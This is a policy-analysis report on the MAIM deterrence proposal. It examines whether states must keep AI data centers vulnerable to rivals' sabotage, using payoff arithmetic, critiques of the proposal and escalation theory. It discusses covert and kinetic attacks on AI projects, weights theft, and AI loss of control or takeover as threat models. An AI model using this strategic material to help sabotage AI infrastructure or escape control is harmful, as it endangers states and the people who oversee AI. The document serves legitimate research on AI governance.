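# Whether mutual assured AI malfunction requires data centers to stay vulnerable

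## The proposal and what it says about vulnerable data centers

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build very powerful AI. Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it may decide not to try. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers. MAIM is the deterrence part of the paper's strategy, which also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically and militarily competitive.

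The proposal starts from the fact that, in the mid-2020s, the most advanced AI systems come from a small number of enormous data centers that their operators cannot easily protect from a determined government. Hendrycks and his co-authors see an opportunity in this, because if every project is easy to sabotage, each state has leverage over the others. It is less clear whether the theory still holds once a state buries its data centers, hides them or spreads the work over many sites, and whether states should stop one another from doing so.

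### The two dangers and the ladder

The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's plain-language summary, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, describes the danger as a dilemma. If a state builds such a system and keeps control of it, the state could undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, it could undermine the security of every state, including its own allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere in either case, and they don't need to work out beforehand which one they face.

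Hendrycks gave examples of the first danger in a podcast interview two weeks after the paper came out. The transcript, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), was published on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. His examples are an AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that a state can find its enemy's nuclear submarines, and one that designs a missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. A state with either could threaten its rivals without fearing their nuclear weapons. Assurances of good intent would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

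Much depends on how fast one state could pull ahead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that it would happen suddenly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they point out that China stayed only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and that a state that falls behind might steal the leader's model. The proposal's answer is intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with perhaps 200 researchers that copies an AI that does research well, and so gains 100,000 AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months at the start of such a process might become an enormous gap in capability by the end. Recursion is therefore the proposal's main example of a red line, the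 act that a deterring state says will trigger its response.

Cold War strategists ranked hostile acts by severity on an "escalation ladder", and Hendrycks and colleagues draw up one for AI. The lowest rung is espionage, in which a state finds out what its rival is building without damaging it. The state can then escalate in four steps: covert sabotage, in which it damages the project while hiding its involvement; overt cyberattack, with visible damage; kinetic attack, meaning physical strikes on data centers; and broader hostilities, in which it threatens things unrelated to AI. In the proposal, a "maiming attack" is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to missile strikes.

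The ladder is spelled out to keep a limited act from looking like the start of a war. Hendrycks expects the lower rungs to be enough. He told his interviewer that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", and he wants data centers built far from cities so that an attack on one would not become an attack on a population. The paper's FAQ includes a denial that the paper advocates attacks. Hendrycks also said in the interview that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he had no reason to think China was already reasoning this way.

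### What there is to attack

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training sets those numbers. The computer runs a batch of text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. After this first phase, called pretraining, developers train the model further on narrower material, such as worked examples and problems with answers that a program can check. A frontier training run, meaning one near the current limit of scale, uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips must keep passing results to one another, so developers prefer to put them close together and join them with very fast links.

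AI projects run in data centers, which contain halls of chips, a power supply on the scale of a town's or larger, and cooling machinery, since nearly all the electricity the chips draw becomes heat. "Compute" usually means the chips and the processing they supply. A project still needs compute after training ends. A fleet of AI researchers, each a running copy of a model, uses chips for as long as it works, so a state could halt an intelligence recursion already under way by cutting off its compute.

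A saboteur could also attack an AI project's software, its weights, the people who know how to run it, or the supply chain that delivers new chips. Destroying a data center deprives the developer of machines and delays its work, but any copy of the weights stored elsewhere survives. A developer whose weights are stolen still has everything it had before. But Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay that such theft is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states, which is what rivals have reason to fear. On that view, a state could practise MAIM without attacking a data center.

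### Denial, punishment and the comparison with MAD

Deterrence theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, as a good lock does for burglary, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the act succeeds, as a prison sentence does. MAIM relies mostly on denial, since a state that expects sabotage to stop its project has little reason to start. It also involves some punishment, because the racing state would lose the money and time it had spent on the project. Threats at the top of the escalation ladder, which extend beyond AI, are outright punishment.

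The state under threat can also use both methods. Wildeford and Delaney sketch how the United States might refuse to live under MAIM. It could punish, by committing itself in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. It could practise denial through hardening, which means using burial, armour, air defence or cybersecurity to make a facility or its computer systems harder to damage. It could also conceal where an AI project runs or how far it has got. They call this course risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm understandings about red lines. Denial by one state weakens denial by the other, because a government that protects its data centers makes its rival less confident that an attack would work.

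The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can still destroy the other after being struck first. Hendrycks said in the interview that he chose the acronym largely for the allusion, and that the two are alike in their shared vulnerability, which power grids and financial systems also have. A state under MAD deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to disrupt a rival's project before it succeeds. The two also differ in what has to stay vulnerable. Nuclear powers under MAD leave their cities exposed while protecting the weapons they would retaliate with, but MAIM leaves exposed the AI project itself, which is the source of the power everyone is worried about.

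### What the proposal's texts claim about exposure

In the 2025 paper, one passage describes the world and another recommends something, and readers have had trouble keeping them apart.

The description comes under the heading "Infeasibility of Preventing Maiming", where Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state cannot at present defend above-ground data centers from advanced missiles, and that burying them would be slow and very expensive. Buried data centers would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could attack during the long construction. This argument is about what is feasible at present, so it could be true in 2025 and false a few years later.

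In its account of how to maintain a MAIM regime, *Superintelligence Strategy* favours "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications". The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. An owner who agrees not to protect a data center gives up protection it could have had, and can later reverse that decision. That is a very different political situation from having a data center that nobody can protect, even though the two data centers look alike from the air.

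The two passages are in slight tension. An agreement not to fortify data centers seems unnecessary if nobody can prevent maiming, and if states do need one, somebody must think that fortification might work. The passages may be consistent if the description covers today's data centers and the recommendation covers later ones. The agreement may also be useful because a half-built bunker can alarm a rival, even if the finished bunker would not have protected very much. But the argument about insiders and hackers still weakens the case for the recommendation, because the more ways there are to disrupt a buried project, the less burying it matters to deterrence.

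The paper's advice on information security is similar. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI developers to be secure against terrorists but do not ask for security against superpowers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter is less careful. It calls for guarding model weights like classified intelligence and does not mention the exception. In the interview, Hendrycks said that security that could keep out a superpower would be very difficult, would take many years and would make the United States less competitive, partly because its laboratories depend on foreign researchers. He added that it would make things less stable. The first three reasons concern feasibility and competitiveness, and better technology could remove them. The last is a reason for a laboratory to stay vulnerable to superpowers even if it could keep them out.

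Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the paper claimed that states *will* behave this way or that they *should*, and they chose to examine only the first claim. Delaney later restated the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a prediction by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will fear for their survival and will forcibly prevent rivals from racing to superintelligence.

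Khoja's comment is the clearest statement on this from the proposal's side. He grants that the paper could have been clearer, then separates its descriptive claim from its prescriptive one. The descriptive claim is that the present has what he calls "fortunate" features. Large AI projects need vast amounts of compute in one place, so states can watch and cripple them, and a large gap in capability gives states a motive to do so. The prescriptive claim is that states should work to preserve this mutual vulnerability as conditions change. He names three possible changes: development might come to need less centralised compute, governments might put projects under tight security that makes them harder to watch or steal from, and states might harden the infrastructure.

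On this account, data centers are vulnerable by lucky accident, and states may later have to keep them that way on purpose. Khoja suggests that states which like the stability might agree to centralise their compute even after the technology stops requiring it, to disclose how much they have and what they use it for, and to refrain from various kinds of hardening. Some of these measures would need both sides' consent, but he thinks one state could impose others, for instance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build a large underground data center. This threat would make the arrangement partly self-enforcing, because a rival could attack the data center during construction, while it is still vulnerable. It would also move the red line much earlier, from autonomous AI research to the start of underground construction.

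Khoja also says a state could escape MAIM without physically hardening its data centers, by threatening all-out retaliation for any maiming attack. He calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible though destabilizing. The data centers would be as easy to hit as before, but nobody would dare to hit them. MAIM therefore requires both that data centers be physically exposed and that rivals be willing to bear the consequences of attacking them.

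### How the 2025 reply restates the position

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and his center funds. They say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Earlier writing had left this ambiguous. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the paper's authors published in TIME in the week of the paper's release, said that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation", and the paper's own conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response". Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove afterwards who did it.

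A state that retaliates can choose what to hurt, such as trade or military forces, so its threat would be just as strong if the rival's data centers were under a mountain. Preemption requires reaching the AI project itself. By choosing preemption, Hendrycks and Khoja make the theory depend more on the vulnerability of AI development than the language of retaliation did.

They call AI development "currently vulnerable" to state sabotage for several reasons. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Defending against all of this soon would take time and effort that developers need to stay competitive. Only the point about size and heat concerns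 the physical exposure of data centers. A state that could no longer strike the buildings could still exploit lax security and fragile supply chains, though blocking the supply of chips might not stop a project that already had them.

The reply also changes the recommendation about fortification. Instead of formal understandings not to fortify, it advises states to avoid hardening AI development "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". This narrower advice leaves room for ordinary protection, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not say where ordinary protection ends. A fence and a competent security team would presumably count as ordinary and a trillion-dollar bunker would not, but an air-defence battery beside a data center could be classed either way.

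Hendrycks and Khoja also treat hardening as evidence of a state's intentions. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had objected that a state racing for superintelligence regardless of the consequences loses nothing by trying, since it would lose its program whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would still slow such a state, even if no attack came, because the state would have to divert resources from research to hardening. It may also turn to less risky methods if its rivals tie the threat specifically to intelligence recursion. If it hardens its projects anyway, after warnings and lesser interventions, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions and can consider what to do next.

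The argument about cost seems sound as far as it goes, but the argument about intentions is weaker. A government might harden its data centers because it fears terrorists or thieves, or because a rival has announced a doctrine of sabotaging data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja guard against this ambiguity by placing the hardening late in a sequence, after the state has dismissed demands for transparency and negotiation. Without that sequence, a rival could infer fairly little about the state's motive from the hardening.

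The essay ends with the stronger claim that a MAIM framework keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable" to each other, while an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic. The emphasis on visibility is new, and it makes sense because a state that can destroy a data center but cannot tell what is running inside has no good way to decide when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to be temporary. They hope it will hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to deterrence based on verification. Data centers would therefore have to stay vulnerable only until that transition, not through every later advance in chips and construction.

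### Three readings of "requires"

Whether MAIM requires vulnerable data centers depends on which of three claims the word "requires" stands for.

**(A) Rivals must be able to disrupt the project by some means.** This almost follows from the definition, since a malfunction that nobody can cause is not assured. The claim doesn't specify the means, so stealing weights or blocking the supply of chips might be enough. It is uncertain how reliable the disruption has to be before a government gives up a project it badly wants.

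**(B) Data centers in particular must stay exposed.** The proposal's texts support this claim unevenly. Hendrycks and Khoja appeal to the size and heat of the buildings, and Khoja's comment depends on compute being in one place. But if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that a buried project is still open to insiders and hackers, a state could lose the option of a missile strike and still have a working threat. The claim becomes much stronger if developers can stop insiders and hackers, because only physical attack would remain. It therefore depends on how well developers can harden or hide a data center, and on whether they can train a frontier model without a large one.

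**(C) States should agree to keep data centers exposed.** This is a recommendation, and it does not follow from either of the other claims. If data centers will stay exposed whatever anyone does, no agreement is needed. If exposure is necessary but fading, an agreement could preserve it, or a strong state could try to impose it on the others by threat. The agreement would still carry a risk, because a rival that can destroy a project this year, but perhaps not next year, has a reason to strike now. An agreement that the rival does not trust to last would do little to remove that reason.

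## Deterrence theory: how much vulnerability the threat needs

Reading (A) leaves open how reliable sabotage has to be. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer. It also helps in judging MAIM's critics, because most of their objections amount to changing one term in the calculation.

### A model of one decision

Suppose a state is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. If it holds back, it gets 0. If it races and nobody stops it, it gains G. If it races and a rival sabotages the project, it loses L, which covers whatever it would have kept by holding back, such as money and time. Let q be the probability that sabotage succeeds. On average, racing is worth

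(1 − q)G − qL

and the state does better to hold back when this is less than zero, which happens when

q > G/(G + L).

If G is 9 and L is 1, q must exceed 0.9, so a rival with an 80% chance of stopping the project would not deter this state. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to a government. But the larger the prize is compared with the loss, the more certain sabotage has to be. If the prize is 99 times the loss, q must exceed 0.99.

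Hardening lowers q. With G at 9 and L at 1, racing is worth 9 − 10q, so each reduction of 0.1 in q adds 1 to the value of racing. If q starts at 0.95, racing is worth −0.5 and the state is deterred. If the state then spends 1 on hardening and brings q down to 0.7, racing is worth 9 − 7 − 1 = 1, and the state races even though its project still has a 70% chance of failing. Hardening can therefore defeat deterrence by denial long before it makes a data center safe.

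Nuclear deterrence follows nearly the same formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, includes a calculation for a nuclear first strike. The attacker disarms its enemy with probability π and gains V, or fails and suffers damage D, and it loses a further amount I in either case. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Without the I term, this is the inequality above, with D in place of L and 1 − π in place of q. But D is enormous compared with L. If L were 891 instead of 1, a prize of 9 would stop being worth the risk once q passed 0.01. Under MAD, even a small chance of retaliation is therefore enough to deter an attack. MAIM threatens mainly the project itself, so its threat is less severe and has to be more reliable.

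The same paper finds no such restraint on an AI race. In the paper's model, a state that waits does nothing to prevent a catastrophe that its rival might cause anyway, so its decision does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. MAIM would use sabotage to restrain the race.

But sabotage may only delay a project. Suppose half of G survives a successful attack. The sabotaged state then ends up with 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, and deterrence requires 9 − 5.5q < 0. No probability q satisfies this, so even a state certain to be sabotaged would race. Certain sabotage would deter it only if the attack destroyed more than eight-ninths of G.

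A rival might attack more than once. If each attack halves what is left of the prize and takes another 1 off the racing state's payoff, racing is worth 0.25 if two attacks are certain and about −1.9 if three are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and research questions, lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. It would depend largely on whether the rebuilt project was as exposed as the original, and a government that had just lost a data center would presumably protect the next one better.

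Punishment changes the result more than anything else. Suppose racing also brings an expected punishment of 5, such as an even chance of losing 10 through an embargo, whether or not the sabotage works. Racing is now worth 4 − 10q, so q only has to exceed 0.4. If sabotage leaves half the prize intact and the punishment is still 5, q must exceed about 0.73, which is demanding but possible. With an expected punishment above 9, the state would hold back even if nobody could sabotage its data centers.

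The model is highly simplified, with one state making one choice at known odds, whereas under MAIM each state both makes and faces threats. It values a gamble at its average payoff, though many governments are risk-averse. It also omits the chance that a state wins the race and loses control of the AI it built, which ought to reduce G. Risk aversion and fear of losing control would both make deterrence easier than the figure of 0.9 suggests.

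Setting the value of holding back at 0 makes deterrence look easier than it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make its promises about AI believable, draws on Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling's point that deterrence needs both a credible threat against an adversary that defects and credible restraint towards one that cooperates. A state that expects sabotage even if it behaves, or expects its rival to race while it waits, expects less than 0 from holding back. If it expects −1, the same as from a failed race, q would have to exceed 1, so no threat of sabotage could deter it.

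### Abecassis's seven conditions

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis assesses the proposal against a checklist based on established work on deterrence. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His conditions are roughly these:

1. A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
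2. Rivals can tell when it crosses.
3. They can explain the line clearly beforehand.
4. They have the means to carry out the threat, and the other side believes it.
5. They have the will, and the other side believes that too.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the expected gain.
7. The government under threat pays attention to costs and benefits.

The probability q depends on monitoring, will and means, because a rival has to notice the project, decide to attack and then succeed. If these three steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, q is only about 0.73. For q to reach 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.97. A threat can therefore be too weak to deter even when every step is likely to succeed.

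Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's main problem. If rivals wait until a state has deployed AI systems that can do research by themselves, they are reacting about as late as possible, and some people expect that research to move too fast for them to respond. A state could also approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. An earlier line would be hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to be very good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities further after training.

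He also finds a circularity in the monitoring plan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could threaten a maiming attack to demand inspections. But to make that threat convincingly, a state must know when a rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to know that. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, also says that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his coauthors acknowledge.

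Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. If it is faster, they say, the inspections could support an earlier red line. This reply answers the worry about speed better than the worry about circularity, because it doesn't explain how the inspections would come about. Ordinary espionage may be enough at first, while laboratories remain easy to spy on.

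Abecassis concludes that sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version of the model. An attack on the hardware has to reach most of it. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. Missiles would have similar trouble covering enough targets. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

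If Abecassis and Mazarr are right, then in the model no probability of sabotage is high enough to deter states. Abecassis expects states to respond by threatening punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. He regards this as a serious loss, because a credible denial strategy is usually more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment.

Whether a delay is enough depends on the prize, G, which is mostly the value of being far ahead. A lead disappears if rivals catch up, so a state with a six-month lead could lose nearly all of G to a six-month delay, even if its project survived intact. The assumption that half of G survives makes sense if the delay is much shorter than the lead, or if the saboteur is too far behind to use the time. Abecassis's objection is therefore stronger against a threat from Russia, which is not a close competitor in AI, than against one from China.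 The objection's strength also depends on how long a delay strikes would cause, and the simulations later in this report are an attempt to estimate that.

Abecassis concedes that risk aversion could help MAIM, since a government might give up a project that looked likely to fail even if the average payoff favoured trying. In the model, a government that counts its losses double has an L of 2, and q need only exceed about 0.82. He adds that fear or ambition could push leaders the other way. He would prefer earlier red lines, such as on chip production.

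Delaney's estimates give a rough idea of how large q might be. He puts about 70 percent on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Given that, he puts about 60 percent on China carrying out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Together these imply a q of about 0.42, which is far below 0.9 and only just above the 0.4 that would be enough with a punishment of 5. Delaney still puts about 60 percent on the United States backing down if the attacks come, which makes the probability of all three steps about 25 percent. His main reason is that the American government would want to avoid a third world war. That is a fear of punishment, so even this fairly sympathetic forecast does not rest on denial alone.

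### The comparison with MAD

Wildeford and Delaney instead list seven features of MAD that made nuclear deterrence work, and say that MAIM lacks or may lack each one. Hendrycks and Khoja have answered some of these points, and Khoja answered others in his comment under the original essay.

| What makes MAD work | Verdict on MAIM | Reply from the proposal's side |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious red line: a nuclear attack | Missing. A state can approach superintelligence gradually. | Intelligence recursion is a usable line, and vague lines can deter. |
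| Visible warning of the attack | Missing. A state might hide its project, and rivals might misjudge one they can see. | True in part, but not yet a serious problem while security is poor and frontier data centers are few. |
| Certainty about who attacked | Missing. AI could help attackers disguise themselves. | MAIM does not need attribution, and physical strikes are attributable anyway. |
| Retaliatory weapons that survive a first strike | Unclear. | Sabotaging a state's AI project does not generally stop that state from sabotaging yours. |
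| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Unclear. Owners can rebuild data centers or move the training. | The uncertainty is real and makes MAIM less stable than MAD. |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear. Advanced AI might escape control. | This danger is one of the reasons rivals would sabotage a project. |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far. | Norms will change as officials grasp the stakes. MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. |

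Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging a theory of preemption by the standards of retaliation. They are right about two of those standards, attribution and weapons that survive a first strike. A state under MAD needs surviving weapons because its enemy would attack those weapons first. But a state that builds a superintelligence has not yet attacked anyone, so its rivals still have their hackers and missiles.

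This defence may apply only during the race to superintelligence, while rivals would still have the means of sabotage. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent the attack.

The objection is much less convincing on visibility and reliability. These determine q, and MAIM needs a higher q than MAD does. A one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation getting through would still frighten most attackers because the damage would be so terrible, but the same chance of successful sabotage would deter hardly anyone. MAIM is a different kind of deterrence, but that difference makes unreliability a bigger problem for it.

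Hendrycks and Khoja have better evidence that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody outside knows exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's example is NATO, which has not said precisely what a Russian jet or drone must do before an ally shoots it down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no ally ever would. A government that cannot tell where q rises sharply may stay well short of that point.

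But in both cases the vague line is backed by the threat of punishment. A nuclear response would be far worse than the failure of a cyberattack, so even a small chance of one is enough to deter. Vagueness weakens deterrence more under denial, because a state that is unsure whether a given step will bring sabotage is also unsure that q is above 0.9.

### When halting costs as much as being maimed

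*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) objects that a state loses its program whether it halts or suffers a maiming attack. If so, L, the extra loss from the attack, is close to zero, and the condition becomes q > 1, which even certain sabotage does not meet.

The objection is strongest if holding back means giving up frontier AI altogether, but MAIM's main red line is only an intelligence recursion. A state that refrained from one could still use its data centers for ordinary commercial and military AI, and a missile strike would deprive it of those uses. L is then the value of the damaged machines and the business they supported, which could be many billions of dollars. Covert sabotage that only spoils a training run destroys much less. This is a problem for the proposal because Hendrycks expects the lower rungs of the escalation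 ladder, where L is smallest, to be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the cost of hardening would still slow such a state, which might also choose less risky methods. Their reply is mostly an argument that MAIM would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence.

Even if all of this is true, deterrence may still fail. Suppose L is zero and the state must spend 1 on hardening. Deterrence would then require q to exceed only 8/9, or about 0.89, so the expense would make deterrence easier if hardening left q unchanged. But hardening lowers q, and a state that expects to gain from racing pays for hardening because the improvement in its chances is worth more than the expense. The threat makes racing less attractive than it would be without saboteurs, but racing may still be better than holding back. A slower race could benefit everyone, especially if safety researchers use the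 time well, but the race would continue, with the leading project better protected than before.

### Effective hardening

Khoja's "effective hardening", the threat of all-out retaliation for any maiming attack, also lowers q by making a rival less likely to order such an attack.

This is deterrence by punishment, used against the saboteur. Suppose a rival expects to lose 9 if the project succeeds, and 100 if it attacks and the other side retaliates. Even if its sabotage is certain to work, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 9%. Wildeford and Delaney cite a real example of such a threat in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

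Hendrycks and Khoja use the power grid to show that vague red lines can deter, but it is also a good example of effective hardening. On their account, rivals leave the grid alone partly because they fear how the United States would respond. If a vague threat can protect an exposed power grid, it might protect an exposed data center too. The evidence is limited, since rivals may have had little reason to attack the grid in peacetime, and a bid for world dominance would give them a much stronger reason to attack. But it supports the racing state's threats at least as much as the saboteur's.

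Effective hardening has weaknesses too. Rivals may not believe a government that threatens nuclear war over a damaged data center, particularly if the damage is small and nobody died. A rival could use salami slicing here as well, with many small acts of sabotage that never justify the promised response. The racing state also cannot retaliate until it knows who attacked, so covert sabotage is the hardest kind to deter by threats, although it probably does the least damage.

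### What punishment can replace

If states rely on denial alone, a demanding version of reading (A) is true. When the prize is large, rivals need a means of disruption that almost always works and that destroys most of the prize.

This makes reading (B) more plausible than it looks from the definition of MAIM. Rivals could in principle get a high q from hackers, insiders and chip embargoes even if every data center were safe under a mountain. But if these methods mostly delay a project, physical attack may be the only form of denial that destroys enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that hacking and infiltration also work only while security is weak enough for rival states to get in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues for cooperation over racing, says that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely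 on the threat of missiles, which it calls dangerously unstable.

Punishment can replace some or all of this vulnerability. With an expected punishment of 5, the state in the model holds back at any q above 0.4, so its rivals could still deter it even if it hardened its data centers a good deal. A large enough punishment would deter it however well protected the data centers were. But little of MAIM would then remain, because states would be threatening each other's economies or cities, as they already can, and only the behavior they were trying to deter would be new.

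The drawback is a greater risk of war. A state can ignore a threat it does not believe, and carrying out a threat severe enough to outweigh world dominance would do extreme harm to the state that made it. The figure of 0.4 also depends on punishing a state even if it wins the race, which a state with superintelligence might be able to prevent. If the same punishment of 5 falls only on a state whose race fails, it adds to L, and q must exceed 0.6.

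Some punishments would not involve bombing data centers or any other attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses a mechanism under which the United States would arrange in advance for some of its own assets, perhaps AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, to degrade automatically on evidence of a violation. The paper compares this to the "snapback" procedure in the United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear program, which could restore sanctions more or less automatically. However, a false alarm could be disastrous, and a way to cancel the penalty might let a very powerful state escape it. The United States could also try to train new AI systems without the mechanism.

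A government has to know that a rival is racing before it can punish the rival or sabotage its project, so punishment does not remove the need to detect the project. A heavier punishment can make up for a data center being hard to destroy, but it helps much less if nobody has found the data center.

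## Escalation theory: whether vulnerability invites early attack

The deterrence inequality describes a state deciding whether to race. A rival that could wreck that state's AI project this year must also decide whether to do so now or wait. Waiting is attractive only if the rival will still be able to do so later, which depends on how long the data centers stay vulnerable.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

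A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. It attacks preventively when no attack is imminent but it expects to be in a worse position later. Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, uses this distinction in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He notes that preemptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually isn't. He considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to an AI race.

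By these definitions, a typical maiming attack is preventive, because a state training a powerful AI has not attacked anyone and may not intend to. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless call MAIM preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Rehman and colleagues described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance, which could itself count as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. The label matters because a state faces less diplomatic backlash for an attack that other governments regard as self-defence.

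Crisis instability means that each side gains by striking before the other does (preemptive attack) or before its own chance passes (preventive attack). The theories of these two kinds of attack apply quite differently to data centers.

### Schelling and the fear of being second

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But either might shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. Schelling asked whether this reasoning could lead two rational players to attack, with a small initial chance of attack growing through a "multiplier" as each side's fear increased the other's.

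A crude calculation shows how a multiplier could work. Suppose each of two governments has a 10% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus half of whatever chance it assigns to an attack by the other. If x is each government's total chance of attacking, then x = 0.1 + 0.5x, so x is 0.2. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, x rises to 1 and war is certain, even though the chance of either attacking for its own reasons is still 10%.

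How strongly each side reacts depends on what it gains by going first. In the nuclear case it could gain a great deal, because a first strike might destroy the weapons the enemy would use to retaliate. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling argued that worrying about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on disarmament. Suppose a country needs to have 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire 200 to leave it with 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire two at each, or 800. A treaty that allows each side 200 missiles therefore gives an attacker about enough, while a limit of 400 gives it only half of what it needs.

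Jason Ross Arnold predicts a similar spiral for AI in his AI Frontiers commentary on observability. A state might reason that its rival will attack if it thinks the state is close to superintelligence, and that the state must therefore attack first. Schelling's householder shoots because a dead burglar can't shoot back. But after a strike on its AI project, the rival would still have its missiles and hackers, so the state that struck first could lose its own project the next day.

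The spiral could still happen if the AI systems in those data centers were also running the rival's cyberattacks and defences, or if the first strike hit the rival's armed forces, which would mean a much larger war. A state that expects sabotage might also speed up its work to finish before the attack comes, leaving its rival less time to decide. This is destabilizing, but the instability comes from a deadline, which is the subject of the other theory.

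### Fearon and the promise that a rising state cannot make

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to do so. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both would prefer to war. Fearon uses the second reason to explain preventive war.

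Suppose two equally strong states are in dispute over something worth 100, and war would inflict losses of 10 on each. Each has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, and both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. Now suppose one state is rising and next year would win with a probability of 0.8. Fighting would then be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to the other state, so it would have to accept any offer above 10 next year, whereas it can get 40 by fighting today.

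The rising state would like to avoid this war, and could promise to offer 45 next year despite its new strength. But next year it can offer 11 instead, and nobody can make it keep its word. The declining state may attack even if it is sure that the rising state will never invade, because it fears the peacetime deal it would have to accept.

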